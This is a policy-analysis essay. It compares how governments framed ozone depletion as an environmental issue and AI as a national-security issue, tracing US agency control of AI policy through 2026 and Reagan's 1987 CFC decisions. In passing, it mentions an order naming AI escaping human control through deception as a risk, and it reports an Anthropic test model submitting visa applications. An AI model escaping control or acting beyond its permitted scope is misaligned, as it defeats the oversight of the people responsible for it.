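# AI as a National-Security Issue and Ozone Depletion as an Environmental One: What Security Framing Does to Restraint

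## Securitization theory and the two cases in outline

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international-relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. They asked why governments treat some dangers as security matters and leave others, sometimes deadlier ones, to ordinary administration. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short introduction to the theory, contrasts traffic accidents with terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year but which governments have cited to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars.

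Ozone depletion and artificial intelligence (AI) are useful cases to compare under this theory. In both, a small number of countries and companies led the development of a valuable technology, and scientists warned that it could harm people everywhere. Governments treated ozone depletion as an environmental problem and agreed to give up the chemicals that caused it. They have increasingly treated AI as a matter of national security. There is disagreement about whether this difference affects the prospects for restraint. Some argue that security framing prevents restraint, others that security agencies can achieve it, and others that the stakes determine both the outcome and the framing.

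### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of the speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) argues that uttering the word "security" is such an act. An official who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it. The analyst does not have to settle whether the danger is real, since officials may put imaginary dangers in this category and leave out grave ones.

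Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its fullest statement in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, claims that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. The referent object is often the state, but it can be a national identity, an industry or an ecosystem. This claim is a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization only if the relevant audience accepts it. Acceptance clears the way for extraordinary measures, meaning actions that bypass ordinary rules, such as secrecy, emergency powers or exemption from normal review.

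Britain's path to the 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the scheme but also shows where it is imprecise. Prime Minister Tony Blair was the actor, and the threat was Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The audience is harder to identify. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, reports the political scientist Paul Roe's view that Blair failed to win the public's moral support but secured Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough to go to war. The timing is uncertain too. McDonald (2008) points out in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that one could date the securitization to the speeches, the vote in Parliament or even the invasion itself.

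The Copenhagen School lists three "facilitating conditions" that give a securitizing move a better chance of success: the form of the claim, the position of the speaker, and the history that people associate with the threat. McDonald complains that its members mention these conditions but do little with them.

Wæver did not think that more security was always better. He argued that the concept of security is modeled on war, a contest in which each side tries to override the other's will, and that calling any issue a security matter applies that model to it. His main evidence came from Cold War Europe, where communist governments could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat and suppress it. Western advocates of détente tried to give those governments fewer excuses to do so. Wæver summed up this aim as "less security, more politics!"

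Wæver extended the doubt to the environment. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, so there is no hostile actor to resist. Security language also favours centralized state responses, which suit many environmental problems badly, and it encourages people to look for culprits abroad and overlook their own share of the damage. Wæver preferred to treat such problems as a matter of economics and ecology together. Critics have since objected that some problems may be so severe that ordinary politics will not mobilize enough effort, and Critical Legal Thinking notes that scholars have made this case for securitizing climate change.

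### Ordinary politics, risk and threats to humanity

Wæver's alternative to securitization is politicization, which means treating an issue as ordinary public policy, open to debate, trade-offs and legislation. Desecuritization means moving an issue out of the security category and back into ordinary politics. It is harder to observe than securitization because nobody can bring it about by declaring that a threat is over; the declaration itself keeps the language of threats in use. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, found that scholars had used the word for four different things. People may stop discussing an issue in security terms while the larger conflict persists. A new threat may replace the old one. The parties may resolve the underlying danger, so that the issue returns to open debate; Hansen calls this rearticulation, and it is the only one of the four that is plainly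 good. Or the issue may drop out of politics altogether, which can silence people who are still in danger.

Securitization also varies in scale. In national securitization, the state is the referent object and the threat is usually a rival. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, conceded that their school had mostly studied this middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups sort one another into friends and enemies. They proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization above that level. In the two cases here, the referent object at the higher level is humanity. A macrosecuritization can unite many national securitizations around a single danger, but rivalry between states can also break it up. The political scientist Nathan Sears has built a theory of why such attempts tend to fail.

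Risk-based securitization, or riskification, is a middle ground between emergency and routine. It treats an issue as a lasting security risk to manage by precaution, without a named enemy or an emergency. By the early 2010s several writers were saying that risk had become the new security and that it made exceptional measures permanent. The Copenhagen School's theory had no proper place for risk, so Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separated the logic of risk from the logic of threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a scheme that sets the two logics beside normal politics. A threat calls for defence against something external and can justify secrecy and unconstrained action. A risk calls for better governance of the conditions that might lead to harm, and it justifies safety margins. In normal politics the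 government may trade the issue off against other goods.

Cars illustrate all of these. Road deaths are usually a politicized issue: legislators weigh lower speed limits against longer journeys, and the losing side can try again next year. A transport agency that treats crashes as a permanent hazard, and requires wide safety margins in every new model regardless of last year's death toll, is closer to the logic of risk. Suppose a minister announces that a rival power could disable every car it has exported, and bans those cars by decree based on classified evidence. This is national securitization if parliament and the public accept it. A campaigner who says that exhaust gases endanger humanity's survival, and that all states must abandon petrol engines at once, is attempting a macrosecuritization. Desecuritization occurs if the minister's successor replaces the ban with a published software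 standard that any manufacturer can meet or challenge in court.

### What officials say and who owns the policy

The main criticism of the theory is that its users pay too much attention to speeches and too little to what agencies do every day. McDonald argues that the framework is too narrow because it concentrates on the words of powerful people, on the moment when they speak, and on threats as the only source of meaning for security. For the first two points he draws on Didier Bigo, a leading figure in the Paris School. Bigo studied immigration in Europe and concluded that it had become a security issue without any single dramatic intervention, largely as police forces and militaries gained jurisdiction over it.

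McDonald's example is Australia, which had set up detention centres for asylum-seekers well before 2001 and where hostile rhetoric about them went back at least to the mid-1990s. In August 2001 the government sent its military to stop the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that had rescued more than 400 asylum-seekers at sea. Within about two months there were securitizing speeches, public consent and extraordinary measures. This looks like a textbook case of securitization, but an analyst who began with the 2001 speeches would miss the earlier detention and rhetoric.

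Thierry Balzacq makes a similar point about the databases that European Union agencies use to exchange information. *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports that as officials connected these systems, some of the staff who worked with them became security professionals, though no one had declared an emergency. The same survey describes Tugba Basaran's research on airport waiting zones, which governments created through ordinary laws. If ordinary laws can create such places, exceptional measures are a poor test of whether securitization has occurred. The survey also explains that the choice of agency affects later debate, because security professionals gain authority by convincing others that they know more about the danger, and other ways of understanding the problem then receive less attention.

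Security rhetoric can also be stronger than the policy that follows it. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of climate politics by Methmann and Rothe, found plenty of apocalyptic imagery in global debates but few extraordinary measures. The usual response was risk management.

It therefore makes sense to measure words and practice separately. The measure of words is what officials, scientists and companies name as the referent object and the threat, and whether they ask for ordinary or extraordinary measures. The measure of practice is policy ownership, meaning which agencies draft the positions, lead the negotiations and control the information. Ownership leaves records, such as lists of delegates, budgets and classification rules, but it is only a rough guide to conduct, since a defence ministry can manage a hazard patiently and an environment agency can hold emergency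 powers. Bigo would count a transfer to the security agencies as securitization in its own right. Keeping ownership apart from speech lets us ask whether the talk brought about the transfer or came afterwards to justify it, a question his approach tends to close.

### The ozone case and the AI case

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, were destroying this ozone. CFCs are stable enough to survive the lower atmosphere, but higher up, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The reactions that destroy ozone do not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.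 The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no cuts. Two months later three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, a loss soon known as the ozone hole. Environment agencies and diplomats led the talks that produced the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required industrialized countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, by 1996 for industrialized countries and by 2010 for developing ones. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

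AI policy also began largely in civilian hands. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI, and an expert group of the European Commission published ethics guidelines. Bias, privacy and jobs were prominent worries. Two kinds of security claim then developed in parallel, both mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One had humanity as its referent object. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The other claim had the state as its referent object and China as the usual rival, and it came with American export controls on advanced chips and a growing role for defence and intelligence agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells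 examined twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. Government documents mixed the language of threat with the language of risk, while the technical organizations leaned towards macrosecuritization. The sample shows that the framings coexist, but because it is small and entirely American, it is weak evidence of which one prevails elsewhere.

### What counts as restraint

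Restraint means accepting limits on one's own development, production or use of a technology, alone or by agreement. It is easy to recognize in the ozone case: a state or company showed restraint when it made or used less of the harmful chemicals than it could have. The American aerosol ban was unilateral, while the Montreal Protocol's cuts were made by agreement. Governments could express the limits in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, and compare them with reported production and trade. Restraint did not have to be total, and the parties to the protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

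For AI, restraint means that a state or developer able to train, release or deploy a more capable frontier model holds back, slows down or accepts conditions that could stop it from doing so. A pause in training, a licensing law and a treaty limit all qualify. Safety testing qualifies only if a bad result can delay or block the model. Export controls meant to keep chips from a rival do not qualify, because they limit someone else's development. Secrecy does not qualify either, because a government can classify a model and continue to improve it.

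This definition excludes much of what governments do in the name of AI security, and it is harder to apply than the definition for ozone. AI has no unit of measurement equivalent to the tonne of CFCs. The closest is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, but better algorithms get more capability from the same amount, so a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models over time. Observers can often tell whether an actor has given something up on AI, but it is much harder to measure how much.

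## How AI became a national-security issue

In 2016 the White House science office led the American government's work on AI policy. In October 2026 President Donald Trump chose his director of national intelligence to lead a task force coordinating that work. The shift took several steps, a few of them in the opposite direction, and civilian agencies have kept more of the work than a comparison of 2016 and 2026 would suggest.

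### Science offices and a defence commission

The Obama administration set out its views on AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2016 report from the National Science and Technology Council, which the White House science office coordinates. The report covered research funding, rules for products such as self-driving cars, fairness and the workforce, and discussed cybersecurity and weapons only near the end. A second report, on automation and jobs, followed in December. The OECD's committee on the digital economy developed the organization's 2019 AI principles, which the United States endorsed.

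The Pentagon ran AI programmes throughout these years, and nobody proposed that the science office should run them. The dispute over who should set AI policy is about commercial models built for general use, and in 2016 the security agencies had no special standing on those.

In its defence authorization act for 2019, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. The commissioners made a securitizing move at the national level in their final report of March 2021, when they warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era and named China as the main competitor.

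The commission could only advise, however. Congress wrote many of its proposals into later defence bills, but the science office kept coordinating policy across the government, as it had under Trump's February 2019 order on American leadership in AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that even that order included a plan for protecting the country's technological edge. They found less of this concern in his December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI.

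### Commerce takes the lead, 2023 to 2024

President Joe Biden gave the Department of Commerce its largest role yet in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of October 30, 2023. The order was based on eight principles. One was that AI must be safe and secure, and the others concerned innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

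Security was still prominent in the order. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. None of these dangers depends on a rival state. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans and test results to the Commerce Department. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug and aircraft makers have similar duties. In their view, a government could impose such a rule through normal politics, without securitization.

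Within days of the order, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The institute's job was to work out how to test AI models, and it had no power to license or block them.

A year later the White House issued the first national security memorandum on AI, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It went to the secretaries of defence and state and the director of national intelligence, and also to the secretaries of commerce and of health. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard*, Brainard (2024), the president's chief economic adviser, defended economic policy on security grounds, arguing that keeping the American lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national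 security.

By late 2024 the White House had framed frontier AI as a security matter in its most formal kind of document, but the memorandum still left the main contact with companies to a civilian body, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. A White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project describes the institute as the industry's "primary port of contact" in government, with channels to the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy. According to the American Institute of Physics, the institute was to run voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the Department of Energy tested for nuclear risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. According to the fact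 sheet, the memorandum also made gathering intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI companies a top priority.

### From Safety Institute to standards centre

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force for the time being. On June 3 the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

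Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His complaint is close to the Copenhagen School's warning about security language, although his aim was to defend companies against rules. The centre stayed in NIST and kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks were to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and resist what Commerce considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

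In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) took the new name as a sign of a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's list of duties partly supports this reading, but testing continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted a year later that the centre had agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. The clearer change was in the threat officials described. They spoke less about what American models might do and more about what Chinese models might do, which resembles Hansen's case of one threat replacing another.

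### The National Security Agency's role in 2026

The administration's relaxed attitude toward American models lasted less than a year. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited number of organizations, and OpenAI announced a cyber-capable system. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, credits these two events with reshaping the government's approach.

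The result was the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and officials from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Commerce, through NIST, has a say in designing the process, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model.

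BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft of the order gave the commerce secretary no say, and that the White House added the secretary later. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30.

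Participation is voluntary. Developers may ask whether a model is covered and may hand it over early, but the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, wrote that the order raised the NSA and the Treasury into "central oversight roles", but "oversight" overstates their power because companies can decline to take part. The order does determine which parts of the government will know most about the cyber abilities of submitted models, and outsiders will find that knowledge hard to check because the tests are classified. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new process to draw on CAISI's existing evaluations because much of the government's technical expertise was there.

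On June 5 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its fifteen addressees include the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the federal personnel office, but not the commerce secretary, whom Biden had included. Most of the text is about speeding up the military's and spy agencies' own use of AI and ensuring that no supplier can switch off or alter a system they depend on, a point already in dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

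Other provisions direct the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology by sharing intelligence, attacking their systems in joint exercises and helping to vet staff. The director of national intelligence is to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries govern it. Trump also rescinded Biden's memorandum, which had made the Commerce institute the industry's main contact. Commerce still claims that role for CAISI in its 2025 statement, but companies can now also turn to the NSA's center.

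### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on AI. On October 4 he announced a task force to accompany it, called the Super Intelligence Force as part of his effort to rename AI "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he wanted it to organize the government's work on AI so that the country keeps its lead and all Americans benefit. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

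Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chairman. The other three leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) described Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads, and listed the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as members. Two of the four leaders, Clayton and Michael, come from security agencies, though Clayton made his career as a financial lawyer and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

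The task force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and settle what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from that date, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a civilian panel. The study will cover risks to computer systems and essential infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

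The force's first case, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The four leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Michael is to build a system for the companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and similar problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the September accord, which Trump calls "morally binding". According to a White House account of the October 15 meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

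The force began with stern language and no new powers. Its most important early decision may be the reporting system. The task of running it went to a defence undersecretary, although a civilian agency could have done it, much as an aviation regulator might run a similar system for near-misses.

### Two studies of official language

If AI policy became more securitized as it moved between agencies, official documents should show it. Two studies of such documents give different impressions.

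Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used software to tag passages in their twenty-five American texts with thirty themes, or codes. The texts they name date from 2019 to 2024. Their sharpest comparison is between a National Security Commission report, which they date to 2019, and Biden's 2023 order. The figures are each theme's share of all the tags in a document.

| Code | Commission report | 2023 executive order |
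|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentions China 696 times. The most common code in the executive order was "risk", at 42.24%. A third document, a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing, had a larger share of its codes under "militarization" than the commission's report did, at 43.7%.

These numbers show that different bodies write about AI differently, but they are poor evidence of a trend. The Congressional Research Service called its briefing *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and Congress had set up the commission to think about defence, so heavy use of military vocabulary was to be expected in both. The threat-heavy texts also come from 2019 and 2020 and the risk-heavy one from 2023, so reading the three as a time series would suggest that American policy was becoming less warlike. Ulloa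 Ruiz and Bas Graells consider whether the administration explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but call the evidence inconclusive. They put more weight on the mandate of the institution that wrote each text.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts from the United States, the European Union and China dated 2023 to 2025. For each, they built a network linking terms that tend to appear within fifteen words of each other, and scored each term by how widely it connects to the rest. In the American network, "risk" scored highest at 0.388, while "right" scored 0.367 and "privacy" 0.347. Neither China nor any adversary was among the top five terms. The terms with the best-connected neighbours were education, employment, finance, justice and health. "Safety" was linked to the engineering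 terms "robustness" and "reliability".

The choice of documents explains much of this apparent conflict with the claim that AI became a security issue in the United States. Guo and Zhang collected laws, executive instruments and strategies for governing AI. The American example they name is Biden's 2023 order, the only text both studies are known to share, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found it to be about risk and regulation. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, and ask only what form this took. Their American results could equally well describe risk-based securitization or plain politicization.

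Neither study includes documents from 2026, when the institutional change was greatest. The June 2026 order has sections on cyber defence, covered models and criminal hackers, but none on workers, consumers or discrimination, all of which Biden's order treated as principles. Repeating either study with the 2026 documents would probably show a sharper turn towards security.

### Britain, the European Union and China

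The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in its science and technology department. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and was to work more closely with defence scientists.

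However, Britain kept the institute in the science department when it added "security" to the name, and weapons and cyberattacks had been on the institute's agenda from the start. The American renaming four months later also shows that names are a poor guide to policy. The United States chose "standards and innovation" for the new name, but a year later it gave the NSA the decision about which models deserve special attention.

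The European Union has moved least toward treating AI as a national-security issue, partly for legal reasons. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The act treats AI much as European law treats lifts or medical devices, as a product that must meet requirements before it goes on sale. Guo and Zhang's European network reflects this approach. Its best-connected term is "high risk", and its most influential cluster includes "conformity assessment" (checking a product) and "notified body" (the organization that does the checking). Security concerns have entered through trade and industrial policy. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argued that geopolitical concerns were entering a field that markets and citizens' rights had long dominated.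 In October 2023 the European Commission listed AI among four technologies whose risks to economic security the member states should assess first.

China's central government made AI a national priority in a 2017 development plan, which described AI as a new focus of international competition. The science ministry was given a leading role in carrying out the plan. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the leadership used security language to mobilize local governments, companies, academics and the public to build more AI, and to build it faster. He attributes the appeal of that language to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the needs of regime security, and he warns that it could harm China's AI ambitions.

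China's rules for public chatbots come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that also polices online content. Guo and Zhang found that the best-connected term in their Chinese texts was *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", and that the term most closely linked to it was "stability". Chinese officials do not have to choose between the two meanings, so a shift from safety to security like the one Britain announced would be hard even to express in their documents.

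### How much the security agencies have taken over

Defence and intelligence agencies have taken over some of the main functions of American AI policy, but not others.

| Function | Lead in late 2024 | Lead in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination across the government | White House policy staff | Task force under the director of national intelligence |
| Deciding which models need special attention | Commerce, through a reporting threshold | Director of the NSA, through classified tests |
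| Unclassified testing | Commerce (AI Safety Institute) | Commerce (CAISI) |
| Collecting companies' incident reports | No dedicated system | A defence undersecretary, who is building one |
| Consumer protection | FTC | FTC |
| Licences for chip exports | Commerce | Commerce |
| Discrimination by AI systems | Several agencies, under the 2023 order | Presidential mandate revoked in 2025 |

The security agencies' largest gain was control of information. They will know which models are dangerous in cyberspace and, if Michael's system works, what has gone wrong inside the companies. They also chair the body that will propose what the government should do next. Commerce kept its testers and export licensing, and the FTC kept consumer protection. No security agency took over the work on discrimination. Trump ended that mandate more than sixteen months before he signed the NSA order, so securitization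 is a poor explanation, and his objection to regulation is a better one.

The Treasury's role also fits badly with a story of military takeover. Under the June order, it leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and helps design the tests for frontier models. Because the whole arrangement depends on the companies' consent, agencies have to ask developers for access and so have less power than "ownership" may suggest.

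Trump's own statements have also varied. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he created the task force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

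Trump moved AI work to security officials even though he rejected the claim that AI threatened humanity and spoke of China mainly as a reason not to slow down. In classic securitization, he would have announced a threat to survival and then claimed special powers to meet it. His approach is closer to Bigo's account of immigration, where jurisdiction mattered more than speeches. The Copenhagen School could answer that Trump was the audience. Companies had shown him models that could break into computer systems, and some of their leaders were calling for a slowdown. On that reading, he was persuaded enough to put intelligence and defence officials in charge, but not to give those officials the power to compel anyone.

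## Who ran ozone policy

In June 1987, Ronald Reagan also had to settle a dispute between agencies over a dangerous technology, but nearly all of those agencies were civilian. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had drafted the American position on CFCs and led the international talks. Their main opponents were the Interior Department and the White House budget and science offices. The Defense Department was one of eleven agencies whose preferences went to Reagan, and he turned down the exemption it wanted.

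### The State Department's mandate

American diplomats need written authority to negotiate a treaty, which they get through a State Department procedure called Circular 175. Allen Wallis, the under secretary for economic affairs, granted it for ozone on November 28, 1986, acting for Secretary of State George Shultz. John Negroponte, the assistant secretary for oceans, environment and science, had requested it. He wanted an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging chemicals, followed by a scheduled reduction of up to 95 percent. Regular reviews of the science would allow governments to change the schedule or the list of chemicals.

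Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later attached the request to a briefing memo, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987). In the request, Negroponte conceded that scientists could not yet say what level of emissions was safe, but argued that his plan would provide "a desirable margin of safety" while they continued their research. His argument is close to Corry's logic of risk.

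EPA supplied much of the policy's substance. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, had recommended the strategy, its staff had written a five-volume assessment of the risks, and it would have to write the domestic rules that put a treaty into effect. A court order also required the agency to decide during 1987 whether to propose new rules. Thomas preferred a treaty. He told a House subcommittee in March that ozone was one of his top priorities, but that other countries might feel less pressure to agree if the United States limited production alone, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*.

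The State Department kept tight control of the delegation. Its *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), which contained the instructions for the April 1987 talks, barred members from supporting any substantial proposal not in the paper. Members needed Benedick's permission to discuss a fallback position with an outsider and had to refer reporters to him or his deputy. The talks were fairly open, though. Six congressional staff members, five industry representatives and four environmental organizations had attended the first round in Geneva alongside the official delegation.

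### The challenge from the Cabinet

Opposition inside the administration grew in early 1987. In a February memo, Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down, and warned that it might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party. The National Security Archive (2024), a private research institute that has published many of the declassified papers, describes a wider group of sceptics around Interior Secretary Donald Hodel.

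The sceptics got their chance through the Domestic Policy Council, a Cabinet committee that Attorney General Edwin Meese chaired when the president was absent. The council could claim the issue because the United States would need domestic regulations to carry out a treaty. As a result, the National Security Council, which usually coordinated foreign and defence policy, did not run the review.

In late April the Geneva talks produced a draft with a freeze, a 20 percent cut and a further 30 percent cut. Negroponte (1987) reported in *Ozone Protection Negotiations* that the budget office, Interior and others had asked for a Cabinet decision on the draft. Their procedural complaint was fair, because only some agencies had approved the Circular 175 authority, at various staff levels, before Wallis signed it, and it now committed the government to a position with broad economic effects. The budget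 office was also reviewing what EPA officials planned to tell the Senate, according to a May 12 memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* file.

The council met on May 20 and reached no agreement. Interior argued that Europe and Japan should first match the American aerosol ban of 1978. Negroponte answered that the United States had proposed this four years earlier and that other countries had refused because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did. The White House's environmental office, the Council on Environmental Quality, objected the same day that it was too late to reverse the American position.

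On May 29 Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, urged Shultz to intervene. Shultz wrote to Meese on June 1 that a few agencies were in effect trying to reopen the whole negotiation. He thought American industry could absorb the first cut with existing products and processes, and would have enough time to develop substitutes before the second. He warned that retreat would embarrass the country abroad and invite what he considered the worst outcome for American industry, controls that Congress or the courts imposed on the United States alone. Shultz proposed to keep negotiating on the existing terms, and to take the matter to Reagan if anyone had compelling objections.

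Meese (1987) replied the next day that the council could finish its review without holding up the talks, and that every interested Cabinet member should be heard. He pointed out that Thomas was now on the council. The National Security Archive reads the letter as a sign that Meese quietly favoured Hodel's side, but he may just have been defending the council as its chairman.

On June 5 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent. Four days later Benedick briefed John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, for the council's next meeting. Benedick believed that Interior and the science office were trying to prevent a treaty by attaching conditions to it, such as mandatory verification and the participation of nearly every country that might produce CFCs. State wanted these things too, but not as absolute conditions for joining.

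The economic officials were divided. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had started out among the doubters. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its talking points for the meeting with Reagan, compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, but said the best available data had persuaded the Council to support a strong protocol. The Council's own cost-benefit study had favoured one.

### Reagan's decision

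The Domestic Policy Council met with Reagan on June 18. He wrote in his diary that he had to decide on instructions for the negotiators and added, "Right now I don't have the answers." A memo from the council listed ten questions for him to settle and which agencies supported each option. The agencies agreed on five of the questions, including the freeze. Their most important disagreement was over the two cuts.

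| Form of the cut | 20% cut, about four years after the treaty took effect | Further 30% cut, about eight years after |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic unless two-thirds of the parties reversed it | State, EPA, Justice, Energy, Health, trade representative, Council on Environmental Quality; also Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | State, EPA |
| Only if a majority of the parties voted for it | Interior | Defense, Justice, Energy, Health, trade representative, Council on Environmental Quality |
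| No cut scheduled for now | White House science office | Interior, Commerce, White House science office |

On June 24 Reagan initialled the options that made both cuts automatic. On all five questions that divided the agencies, he chose the option State and EPA preferred.

The memo also does not fully match the usual list of opponents. The trade representative supported an automatic first cut and differed from State only on how the second cut should take effect. Benedick had counted that office as leaning towards State, although the National Security Archive names the trade representative among the officials who tried to weaken the treaty. The budget office, which had helped to bring about the Cabinet review, is not listed as supporting any option.

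Only State and EPA wanted the second cut to be automatic. The largest group of agencies wanted a second cut of 30 percent that would need a new majority vote of the parties years later. Interior, Commerce and the science office would have left the second cut out. If Reagan had sided with the largest group, the treaty might have promised little more than a freeze and a 20 percent reduction, because the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union were already resisting the second cut.

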